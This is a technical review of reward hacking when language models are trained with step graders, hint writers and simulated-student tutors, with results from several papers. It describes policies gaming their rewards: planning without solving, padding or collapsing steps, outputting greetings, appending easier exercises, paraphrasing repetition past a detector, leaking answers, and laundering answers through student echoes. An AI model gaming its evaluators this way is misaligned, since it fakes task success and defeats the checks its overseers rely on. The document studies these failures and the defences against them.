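Reinforcement learning ordinarily credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this convention is the main cause of reward hacking with step graders. In their example, a wrong solution has three steps of planning followed by six of working. The grader gave the planning steps high scores and several of the later steps negative ones. Under the sum, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps received negative credit, as low as −1.24. The update would make the model plan more and try to solve the problem less often.

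Their alternative, called PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the same credit, namely the lowest score in the solution. Steps after the worst one get zero. To approximate this in ordinary training software, the researchers weight each score before adding them up:

weighted score of step i = score of step i × exp(−score of step i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all steps j of exp(−score of step j ÷ T)

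The constant T is 0.1, so low scores get nearly all the weight. In the five-step example, the weighted scores add up to 0.203, and adding the ten padding steps raises the total only to 0.209. With this weighting, every step in the researchers' own nine-step example received negative credit, and the first mistake received the most negative credit.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a grader they had trained on human judgments of individual steps. With the sum of step scores as the reward, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum step score, the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers, and on one benchmark this method reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training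 steps. Combining step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%.

Most of the combination's lead came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the combination also came first with two other starting models, by two to three points, so it probably has some advantage.

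The minimum delayed reward hacking without preventing it. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the grader's reward eventually went up while accuracy went down. In the main run this happened at step 270. Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies failed:

- With the sum, a policy learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute an expression with three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to apply and never substituted a number.
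- A policy learned to write everything as one step. The researchers had compared step scores with the average step score in the rest of the group, which penalized solutions with more steps even when their overall scores were equal. The policy stopped leaving blank lines, so the software saw a single enormous step. Calculating the comparison over tokens instead removed the incentive.
- The policies trained on step scores alone ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The grader scores a step from the question and the preceding text, so it cannot know that no solution will follow.

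A better rule for combining scores could not fix the last failure, which the researchers consider inevitable with this type of grader. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems helped, because a greeting does not match any of those answers.

Even with this combination, training collapsed in a run with doubled step scores. At training step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses whose final answers the checker accepted, and accuracy fell sharply four training steps later. The researchers tried giving repetitive responses no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their detector missed.

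### Two graders that failed in opposite ways

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared two families of open process reward models, from Skywork and Qwen. They first used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions and their questions. A good grader should ignore the edits that changed only the style and heavily penalize those that broke the logic. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

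| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both graders passed the style tests. They did worse on the logic tests, especially Skywork, whose scores hardly changed when a solution included an invented assumption. Qwen cut the scores of some of these solutions to zero and left many others unchanged, a split that its averages don't show. The results for unrelated questions are hard to interpret because the study's text describes Skywork as much better at detecting the mismatch, while its table of averages puts Qwen slightly ahead.

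In a separate test, the researchers used the graders' internal workings to search for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Some graders were far easier to fool than others.

The researchers then trained a small policy on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a grader's score as the reward. Reward passed 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With the Qwen grader, reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. With a small Skywork grader, reward rose more slowly, from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

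To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions had averaged 0.246, so training had raised the score by 0.395, and the rewording removed 43% of that gain. The remaining 57% should not be counted as better reasoning, because accuracy had barely changed.

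In the earlier test, the same kind of rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. That test used a larger Skywork grader, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that style can appear to have little effect on a grader's scores until a policy starts optimizing for the style that scores higher.

The policy trained with the Qwen grader gave the same response every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is nearly identical to one of the phrases that fooled the answer checkers. Here, though, accepting it was consistent with the grader's task, which is to find the first wrong step, because the sentence contains no mistake. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum of the Qwen grader's step scores as the reward, so adding steps could lower the reward but never raise it. For Skywork, which estimates the probability of success, they used the score of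 the last step. The policy trained with Skywork learned to write elaborate, flawed reasoning that appeared to be making progress.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step stops padding but can favor saying very little, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' longer runs. The combining rule may not be the whole explanation, because both graders that rewarded these near-empty outputs judged whether steps were correct. A grader that estimates the chance of success should give a bare opening a low score on a hard problem, even when only the lowest step score counts. Tiwari and colleagues changed the grader and the combining rule together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

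The experiment also left little chance of earning rewards by solving problems, because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of its training problems. Cheng and colleagues' policies could already solve many problems, and they improved for a couple of hundred steps before the hacking began.

### Graders that write out their checks

A grader that reads the whole response before giving its verdict should detect when the response contains no solution. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such graders in *ScalePRM*. Their best one writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

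The researchers produced the training data without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and they kept the majority verdict on each step. On 788 steps they annotated themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the checking model the reference answer produced a slightly worse grader. The checking model tended to mark flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right, which is the mistake that step grading should avoid.

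In the simplest version of the reward, the policy got 1 if the grader's final verdict was yes and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy earned this reward by adding an unrelated exercise that it could solve. Given a problem about the length of a morning walk, it worked through several steps and answered 2.5, when the correct answer was 204. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. Both graders that checked individual reasoning steps were awarding perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A grader that judged only the final answer was not gamed until about training step 400.

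The researchers stopped this by giving a response no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With this format rule, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy that learned from the true answers. The lead was about the same when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem, so it was probably not due to chance in single attempts.

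They also tried to use the step verdicts directly. One reward combined the share of steps marked correct with the final verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

The policy responded by splitting its work into smaller steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, reaching the same correct answer both times. If the grader faults one step, the first part of the reward is 0.379 for the shorter solution and 0.390 for the longer one. When every output in a group gets the same final verdict, only this part of the reward differs between them, and GRPO magnifies the small difference by dividing by the standard deviation. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers compared.

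A different reward, which divided each step's verdict by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. A correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, and the policy put its entire solution into one step.

The most accurate version rewarded only correct steps in accepted solutions and penalized only wrong steps in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the reward used only the final verdict. But without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions grew longer and longer, and the grader marked few of their steps as wrong. Much of the benefit of checking steps seems to come from a better final verdict, which Rahman and colleagues could use without letting the policy raise its reward by changing the number of steps.

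Similar problems occur when the intermediate output is a critique. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses, and rewarded them partly for making the same points as a human critic. When the score measured how many of the human's points a critique covered, the policy wrote far too many points, so the researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes extra points. Late in longer runs, the policy began repeating identical critiques. The reward for critiques rose, but the policy's choices between responses got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

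Paying for human critiques made sense because they helped GPT-5-mini judge whether other critiques were sound. On a test of 49 examples, it judged correctly 49% of the time by itself and 86% of the time when it could compare a critique's main points with a human's.

### Counting step scores only when the result is right

Another approach is to ignore the reasoning score unless the final result passes an outside test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply such a gate to programming, with a method that they first called Posterior-GRPO. The policy writes its reasoning and then a program, and the program runs against a set of test cases. The reward is

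reward = format + tests passed + (tests passed × reasoning score)

The format and test scores are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. If the software just added the three scores, a failing program with perfect-looking reasoning would earn 2, the same as a working program with a reasoning score of 0. With the gate, a failing program earns at most 1 and a working program in the right format earns at least 2, so a high reasoning score can't make up for a failed test.

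A seven-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 58.5% on a group of programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on the test results and format alone, and 50.4% before training. The reasoning grader was not very accurate. Given a sound and a flawed piece of reasoning about the same programming problem, it preferred the sound one 62.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored only 66.9%. The gate apparently allowed the policy to benefit from a grader that would have been risky as the main reward.

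Wang and colleagues also used a gate, rewarding a critique only if the policy had chosen the better response. Across seven test sets, accuracy averaged 63.4% with the gate, 62.8% without it and 61.6% with no reward for critiques. (The paper reports 64.8% for the gated version, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The gate therefore added only 0.6 points, although training without it stagnated in the later stages.

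A gate blocks the crudest exploits in this section by ignoring the reasoning score of any response that fails an outside test. A greeting, an empty opening or a plan with no solution fails that test. The appended exercise would also fail, as long as the test checks the answer to the original problem.

A gate does not check whether the reasoning produced the result. A solution that reaches the right answer through a miracle step passes, so the step grader has to detect the flaw. When there are only two possible answers, about half of random guesses also pass. Fan and colleagues found that programs with flawed reasoning sometimes passed their tests by chance, and that some programs with sound reasoning failed because of a small slip, such as a missing import. The gate gives that sound reasoning no credit.

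The policy can also game the reasoning scores of outputs that pass the gate. If all eight programs in a group work, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from them, but the gated version ranks them by their reasoning scores. Fan and colleagues consider this an advantage because the policy can keep improving on problems it already solves. But on those problems, the differences in reward come entirely from the fallible grader, and a policy could raise its score through style alone. The repetitive responses that ended Cheng and colleagues' run had correct final answers, so they would have passed a gate.

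## Hints rewarded for helping a solver, and the answers they can leak

A policy that writes hints for a second model, the solver, can leak the answer in a hint. Testing the final result offers little protection against this answer leakage. The solver usually tries each problem several times, and the hint's reward is the solver's success rate, so a hint that leads to six correct answers in eight tries receives a reward of 0.75.

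Some researchers train a hint writer to work alongside the solver permanently and suggest approaches the solver would not have tried. Others use hints only while training the solver, because under GRPO the solver learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and a hint can produce the first successes.

### Why the answer is the cheapest hint

Suppose a solver must count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is (333 − 66) + (200 − 66) = 401. The table shows four possible hints, with made-up success rates and the resulting GRPO advantages.

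| Hint | Solver's successes in eight tries | Advantage of the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Count each kind separately, then deal with the overlap. | 4 | −1.45 |
| The three counts are 333, 200 and 66. | 7 | 0.13 |
| Subtract 66 from 333 and from 200, then add the results. | 8 | 0.66 |
| The answer is 401. | 8 | 0.66 |

Training would make the only hint that leaves the solver some thinking to do less common. Stating the answer earns the top reward, and it is the cheapest way to do so, because the writer doesn't need to know what the solver finds difficult and can use the same sentence for every problem. The third hint earns just as much without mentioning 401, although it leaves only arithmetic. (In a conversation, a tutor can also give an answer away in pieces over several turns.)

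No sharp line separates helping a solver from leaking the answer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a prompt with three levels of hint, from a pointer to the key concept up to "substantial guidance", none of which may reveal the final answer. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) tested 18 open models as hint writers and found a trade-off between making hints informative and avoiding leaks.

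The seriousness of a leak depends on what the hint writer sees and what the hints are for. A writer that sees only the problem has to solve it before it can leak the answer. If the writer and solver will always be used together, they still produce a correct answer, but the writer has learned to solve problems instead of guiding the solver. A writer that sees the reference solution can leak every answer without solving anything, and a solver or student that learns from its hints may learn very little.

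### RLAD and the hint-only test

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, trained a hint writer and a solver together on mathematics problems. Their hints, which they call abstractions, are short descriptions of a useful technique, fact or pitfall. The writer sees the problem but not the answer. Its reward is the solver's expected accuracy:

reward of a hint = average of (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) over the solutions written with that hint

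The researchers told the hint writer not to reveal the solution and had a language-model judge check that the hints did not contain the answer. An instruction alone is weak protection in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces violations that earn more reward. The paper's reward formulas include no penalty for a hint that the judge flags. A judge that looks for the answer should catch "The answer is 401", but it would have no grounds to flag the hint about subtracting 66.

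Qu and colleagues also ran a hint-only test, in which they gave the base model a hint without the problem and sampled 16 responses. None reached the correct answer. This test can catch a disguised answer, since a model that reads only "the result is one more than 400" can still reply 401. But it can miss a hint that gives away most of the solution and makes sense only alongside the problem. The three counts in the example would probably pass, because the model would need the question to combine them correctly. A hint can also pass by luck. If the model could recover the answer from it 10% of the time, there would still be about a 19% chance that all 16 samples failed.

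*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more sensitive test for multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers trained two models to guess the answer without seeing the image or the question. One saw only the options, and the other also saw the hint. If the second model guesses better, the hint carries information about the answer, perhaps in a form that nobody thought to look for.

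The timing of the test in *RLAD* matters more than its sensitivity. Qu and colleagues ran it on hints from a stronger model, o4-mini, that they gave the hint-writing model to imitate before reinforcement learning began. The test doesn't cover the hints that the hint-writing model learned to produce afterwards.

To prepare these examples, the researchers discarded hints that leaked the answer, then kept only those that raised a solver's success rate. The second filter can increase the share of leaky hints that the first one missed. Suppose 2% of the hints that pass the first filter partially leak the answer and all of those help, while 40% of the clean hints help. Partial leaks then make up about 5% of the hints that pass both filters.

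Qu and colleagues name three flaws in the simple reward:

- The writer can solve the problem itself, which earns a high reward but doesn't make a good hint.
- If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward gives the writer nothing to learn from.
- The solver can learn to ignore the hints, however useful they are.

To fix this, they mixed in problems without hints and set the reward for those to zero, while a penalty kept the solver close to its original behavior. The solver could then gain reward only on problems with hints, which encouraged it to use them. The hint writer's reward formula stayed the same, so it could still get as much reward as before by solving the problem and passing on the result. It may even have received more, since the solver was learning to follow hints.

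The remedy had a small measured effect. On the 2025 AIME, average accuracy with hints was 37.1% when the researchers left out the problems without hints, and 37.5% when they included them with zero reward. Accuracy rose to 42.5% when they trained on easier problems first. A solver trained by reinforcement learning without hints scored 37.9%.

Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the benefit. The trained writer's hints raised o4-mini's accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%, and a much weaker writer is unlikely to have known many answers that o4-mini couldn't find. But training did make the hints more explicit. After training, a language model classified a notably larger share of them as "blind-follow" hints, procedures that a solver can carry out without further insight. The published examples are general formulas, such as a way to count the digits of a large power, so a blind-follow hint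 isn't necessarily a leak. But a hint that solved most of the problem would also count as blind-follow, and it could pass both the judge and the hint-only test.

*RLAD* also optimized its hint writer less heavily than a long GRPO run would have. Scoring hints continuously would have taken too much compute, so the researchers fine-tuned the writer on batches of hints they had already scored.

### A small writer for a larger solver

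Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, left the solver unchanged and trained only the writer. The writer had 7 billion parameters and the solver 32 billion, both from the Qwen2.5 family. For each problem, the writer produced eight lists of up to ten hints without seeing the answer. The solver made 128 attempts per list, divided as evenly as possible among the hints. The researchers compared two rewards for a list:

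max-of-max = 1 if any attempt with any hint is correct, otherwise 0

max-of-mean = the success rate of the best hint on the list

With 13 attempts per hint, a list that produces only one correct attempt earns 1 under max-of-max and 1/13, or about 0.08, under max-of-mean. A list with one hint that states the correct answer earns about 1 under both, provided the solver uses it. Max-of-mean gives the writer finer feedback, but it also rewards leaking an answer far more than giving a hint that works occasionally. Under both formulas, one good hint is enough for a high reward, so a writer could offer ten different guesses at the answer and, if one is right, the nine wrong ones would not lower its reward.

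The test set had 1,000 problems that the solver had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. The table shows pass@128, the share of these problems that it solved at least once in 128 new attempts.

| Hints given to the solver | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
| The trained writer's hints for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from the untrained 7B writer | 28.9% |
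| Hints from an untrained 32B writer | 33.8% |
| Hints from the 7B writer trained with max-of-max | 35.3% |
| Hints from the 7B writer trained with max-of-mean | 39.2% |

Without hints, the solver succeeded on 19.0% of the problems, because the selection can keep problems that the solver has a small chance of solving. About half of the gain from 19.0% to 39.2% came from reinforcement learning, and the rest came from the untrained writer's hints.

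The researchers got the 23.9% figure by swapping the trained writer's hints between problems. Swapped hints worked about as well as generic ones, so roughly 15 of the 20 points depended on the hint matching the problem, not just on adding text to the prompt. The swap can't distinguish good advice from a leaked answer, because neither is much use on a different problem. The trained writer's hints also raised the pass@128 of Llama-3.3-70B, a solver from another family, from 26.2% to 34.3%, but a leaked answer would help any solver too.

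The hint writer could probably have leaked some answers, because the same 7B model got 16.3% of the test problems right in a single attempt when Labiad and colleagues trained it to answer directly. They therefore audited the hints by giving the 32B model the reference answer and one hint at a time and asking whether the hint revealed the answer. The 32B model flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. If it caught every hint that revealed an answer, such hints can explain at most 3 of the 20 points.

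The audit did not test for partial solutions. Its prompt told the auditor to look only for the answer's value or an equivalent expression, and to answer "no" if a hint gave only a method, a reformulation or a partial set-up. In the published examples, the trained writer does more of the solver's work than the untrained one. One problem asks for a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients count the ways to share identical balls among five jugglers, with at most seven each. It then asks for the number of ways to share 25 balls. The untrained writer suggested general techniques, such as expanding the function with the multinomial theorem. The trained writer wrote out the polynomial for one juggler and explained that its fifth power covers all five, which answers the first half of the question. The hint did not include the reference answer, 926, so the auditor had no reason to flag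 it.

The solver's low success rate is stronger evidence against widespread leakage. With the trained writer's hints, only 2.2% of individual attempts succeeded, compared with 0.2% without hints. Hints that gave away the answer or nearly all of the solution should have led to success much more often. When the researchers used all 128 attempts on one randomly chosen hint, the solver solved 22.7% of problems, but it solved 39.8% when they divided the attempts among ten hints. Variety among the hints therefore seems to have mattered more than any single decisive hint. Still, the flagged hints could account for up to a fifth of the successful attempts if the solver always used the answers they stated.

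The solver model also served as the correctness judge. It had the reference answers, which made judging much easier than it would have been without them. But pass@128 counts a problem as solved after a single accepted attempt, so it magnifies false positives. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in 1,000, and its errors were independent, pass@128 would count about 12% of the problems the solver never solved as solved. Using the same judge with and without hints reduces this concern, unless the hints change the kinds of wrong answers the solver writes. The 16.3% for the directly trained 7B model is less certain, because that model had learned from this judge's verdicts. Labiad and colleagues list evaluation that is robust to the judge as future work.

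### Writers that see the solution

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a hint writer to help a solver that would later have to work without hints. When the solver failed a problem in all eight attempts, the writer received the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution. A hint that leaked the answer or a key intermediate calculation earned a reward of −0.2. Every other usable hint earned a reward equal to the product of two quantities.

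One is the probability that eight new attempts include both successes and failures. If p is the solver's success rate with the hint, this is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The reward is 0.99 when four of the solver's eight attempts succeed, 0.66 when one or seven succeed, and zero when all eight do. The researchers chose it to favor groups of attempts that GRPO can learn from, but it also gives nothing to a hint that states the answer if the solver copies that answer every time.

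A hint can still do the hard step and leave the solver to fail half the time through other mistakes. To discourage this, Xia and colleagues measured how much the solver's correct solutions depended on the hint:

reliance = log probability of the solution with the hint − log probability of the same solution without it

A hint that suggests factoring an expression should produce low reliance, because the solver might have tried that anyway, while a hint that writes out the factors should produce high reliance. The researchers averaged reliance over the tokens of each correct solution and multiplied the reward by exp(−reliance ÷ 0.3), counting negative values as zero. An average reliance of 0.3 therefore cuts the reward by 63%.

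Reliance climbed steadily during training without the discount but stayed low with it, and the writer then produced shorter hints with fewer formulas. A 7B solver trained with the discount and given no hints at test time averaged 44.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.7% without the discount and 41.1% for ordinary GRPO.

A giveaway number may add little to an average over a long solution, so the discount can miss it. One hint that the paper presents as a conceptual strategy gives the length of a trapezoid's shorter diagonal as "just above 25", when it is exactly 25. A judge looking for that exact value could miss this hint too.

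Filters that compare text can also miss leaked answers. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, used an evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning to improve the guidelines for a model that sees the reference answer while writing prompts. Their software rejected a prompt if it repeated too many of the answer's short character sequences, not counting those already in the question, or if it contained a phrase such as "The final answer is 42." The researchers acknowledge that the overlap stays low when a prompt rephrases the answer or states only the conclusion of a long solution.

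Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, measured the damage from unrestricted leakage. They gave a 7B teacher model a problem and its solution, had it write an explanation, and later trained student models on the explanations. The teacher's reward rose with the probability that a student model assigned to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The reward fell when the explanation used words that were predictable to the teacher, which had seen the solution, but surprising to a student that had seen only the problem and the explanation so far.

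This penalty depends on whether the explanation leads up to the answer. If it opens with "401", the student model assigns that number a very low probability, and the penalty is large. After a sound derivation, the student assigns 401 a high probability, so the penalty for stating it is small. The penalty includes the surprise of the most surprising word as well as the average, which makes it harder to hide one giveaway word in a long explanation.

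When the researchers removed the penalty, the teacher learned only to repeat the solution. Students trained on its output averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, down from 39.2% before training. With the full reward, students averaged 49.5%.

An explanation can also do harm without copying the solution. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B solve the same problems with and without seeing the answers. When they showed it an answer, they asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of solutions, without reinforcement learning. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on 500 competition problems, and the other copy scored 78.9%.

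Most of the loss came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, which often led it to state the answer early and then justify it. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. A correctness filter can't detect this problem, because all the solutions end with the right answer. A penalty like the one Cetin and colleagues used might reduce it, since it discourages steps that seem natural only if you already know the answer.

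## Tutors trained on simulated students

Researchers often train tutors on conversations with a second language model that plays the student. The student model's parameters are frozen, and the tutor's reward depends on how well the student does on a test after the conversation. A tutor can leak the answer by leading the student to say it first, which can be harder to catch than a leak in a single hint.

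### Success on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a seven-billion-parameter tutor with a method now known as TutorRL. The tutor saw a mathematics problem but not its answer, and discussed it with the student, Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the same problem eight times with the dialogue still in view. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, gave four verdicts on the dialogue, two on whether the tutor had revealed too much and two on its style. Apart from small adjustments for format, the reward was

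reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ × rejection

where rejection is 1 if any of the four verdicts is negative and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the weight λ, which sets the price of a rejection.

The dialogue stays in the student's view, so a student that has been told the answer only needs to copy it. Suppose the student succeeds 95% of the time when the tutor states the answer and 55% of the time when the tutor only guides it. If the judge rejects 90% of the dialogues that state the answer and 10% of the others, the average reward is 0.95 − 0.9λ for telling and 0.55 − 0.1λ for guiding. Guiding gets the higher reward only when the penalty λ exceeds 0.5. If the judge catches only half of the dialogues that state the answer, λ has to exceed 1.

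The table shows results on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, counted the leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
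| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 12.6 points | 5.3% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away nearly everything. Larger penalties generally reduced both leaks and the student's success. But a penalty of λ = 1.25 did better than λ = 1 on both measures, so small differences between neighboring settings probably mean little. At low penalties, the tutor also learned to leave the student a trivial last step, such as "2+3=?".

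In the fixed-penalty version, any rejection sets the whole reward to −λ, even if the student succeeds. In the example above, guiding the student therefore earns a higher reward than a leak the judge catches, at every λ. But a leak the judge misses still earns 0.95, compared with 0.55 for honest guidance, so training still favors leaks that the judge doesn't recognize.

The judge's instructions covered leakage and style but not whether the tutor was right. In the paper's example of good tutoring, a student pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of its square key and got 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81, confirmed it as correct, and added that "we're not giving the answer away".

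### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledged that a better measure of learning would be whether students can later apply it elsewhere. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a reward around a test of this kind, though the student takes it immediately. Two of the three had also worked on TutorRL. Their method, Eduardo, sets three conditions:

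- The student takes the test on a variant of the problem that it has not discussed with the tutor.
- During the test, the student sees only its own side of the dialogue. The software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)".
- Giving away the solution has a cost, which a judge imposes through pass-or-fail gates.

In one pair of problems, the tutor and student discuss the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The test then asks for the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. If the tutor announces 53, the software hides the message, and 53 would be wrong for the new problem anyway. The student benefits if it has written out a method, such as dividing by small primes in turn and adding the ones that divide evenly.

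A tutor whose words are hidden can still pass on the answer by stating it and asking the student to repeat it, which moves the answer into text that stays visible. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and call it answer-echo laundering. An echoed number is useless on the new problem, but an echoed method would still help. Even an echoed list of factors would help in this pair, because the two numbers share four of their five prime factors.

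Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the structure of the solution. The same model then solved each variant in a fresh session without seeing the stated answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. This check could miss a mistake that the model made both times. The student also tried every variant 16 times without tutoring. The researchers rejected variants that it solved more than 75% of the time or whose success rate differed from the original problem's by more than 37.5 percentage points.

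These untutored attempts also provide the starting point for measuring the student's learning. If "before" is the success rate on the variant without tutoring and "after" is the rate in 16 attempts following the dialogue, then

gain = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before), if the rate rises

gain = after − before, if it stays the same or falls

A rise from 40% to 55% is a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 0.25, because the student has covered a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A rise from 80% to 85% is also a gain of 0.25, and a fall from 40% to 30% is a gain of −0.10. With only 16 attempts, the gain from one dialogue is very noisy. In the first example, random variation in the final test alone gives the gain a standard error of about 0.2, so the measure is useful mainly as an average over many dialogues.

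### Two pass-or-fail gates

The judge during training was Qwen3.6-27B. It read the problem, the correct answer and everything the student had seen. It then voted three times on each of two questions, and the majority vote decided each answer.

One gate rejects a tutor that hands over the solution, whether by stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaving the student only arithmetic. This applies even if the tutor phrases the step as a question, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as doing the factoring for the student. The gate is much broader than the audits of single hints, which mostly looked for the answer's value.

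The other gate checks whether the tutoring was correct. It rejects a dialogue if the tutor says something false, confirms or never addresses a student's mistake, or never engages with the problem. To counter answer-echo laundering, it also rejects dialogues in which the tutor gets the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied.

A dialogue that fails either gate earns −0.2. One that passes both earns the student's gain. If the gain is positive, the software reduces it when the tutor's turns exceed a budget of 150 tokens of visible text and 512 of private reasoning per turn. A 300-token message gets a multiplier of 0.5, and the dialogue's multiplier is an average that gives longer messages more weight, so a tutor can't hide a lecture among short remarks. One 300-token lecture and nine ten-token remarks give a multiplier of 0.62, whereas a simple average over turns would give 0.95.

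In the fixed-penalty version of TutorRL, which also had a gate, an undetected leak earned more than good teaching. Under Eduardo's test, such a leak should earn about as much as good teaching, so the researchers did not need to balance a penalty against the reward for learning. They used the same settings for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

Instead of using leakage as a gate, *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged it with other qualities. It scored each dialogue on eight qualities, including leakage control, accuracy and emotional support, then compared each score with the rest of the group and averaged the results. Suppose a dialogue that leaks the answer is 1.5 standard deviations below average on leakage control and 0.3 above average on each of the other seven. Its overall advantage is (−1.5 + 7 × 0.3) ÷ 8, or about +0.08, so training would reinforce the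 dialogue.

An outside judge scored PEARL's tutor 41.1 out of 100 for leakage control before training and 76.5 after. Leaking may also have lowered several of the other scores, such as the one for guiding by questions. PEARL's own reward model gave the trained tutor 89.3 for leakage control, about 13 points more than the outside judge did. The gap was 23 points for the untrained tutor, so it looks like the reward model gives higher scores in general, and not like something the tutor learned to exploit.

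Some evidence for gates comes from medical teaching. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) used a reward with a veto to train a tutor for groups of medical students. Removing the veto cut one of three quality scores from 8.26 to 6.92 and barely changed the other two. Removing the reward for clinical accuracy and safety cut the same score only to 7.55.

### What happened without the gates

Macina and colleagues trained three more versions of their 4-billion-parameter tutor, leaving out one condition each time. They tested all four on 494 new problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging leakage. The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the tutor wrote the next message in real teaching dialogues from the MathDial collection. A separate reward model compared that message with the human teacher's.

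| Version | Student's gain | Dialogues that gave away the solution | Wins against human teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Same problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, while the student's gain barely changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain largely overlap (0.21 to 0.29 with the gates and 0.20 to 0.27 without), but those for how often the tutor gave away the solution are far apart (27% to 35% with the gates and 57% to 65% without). The simulated student seems to reach a gain of about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it.

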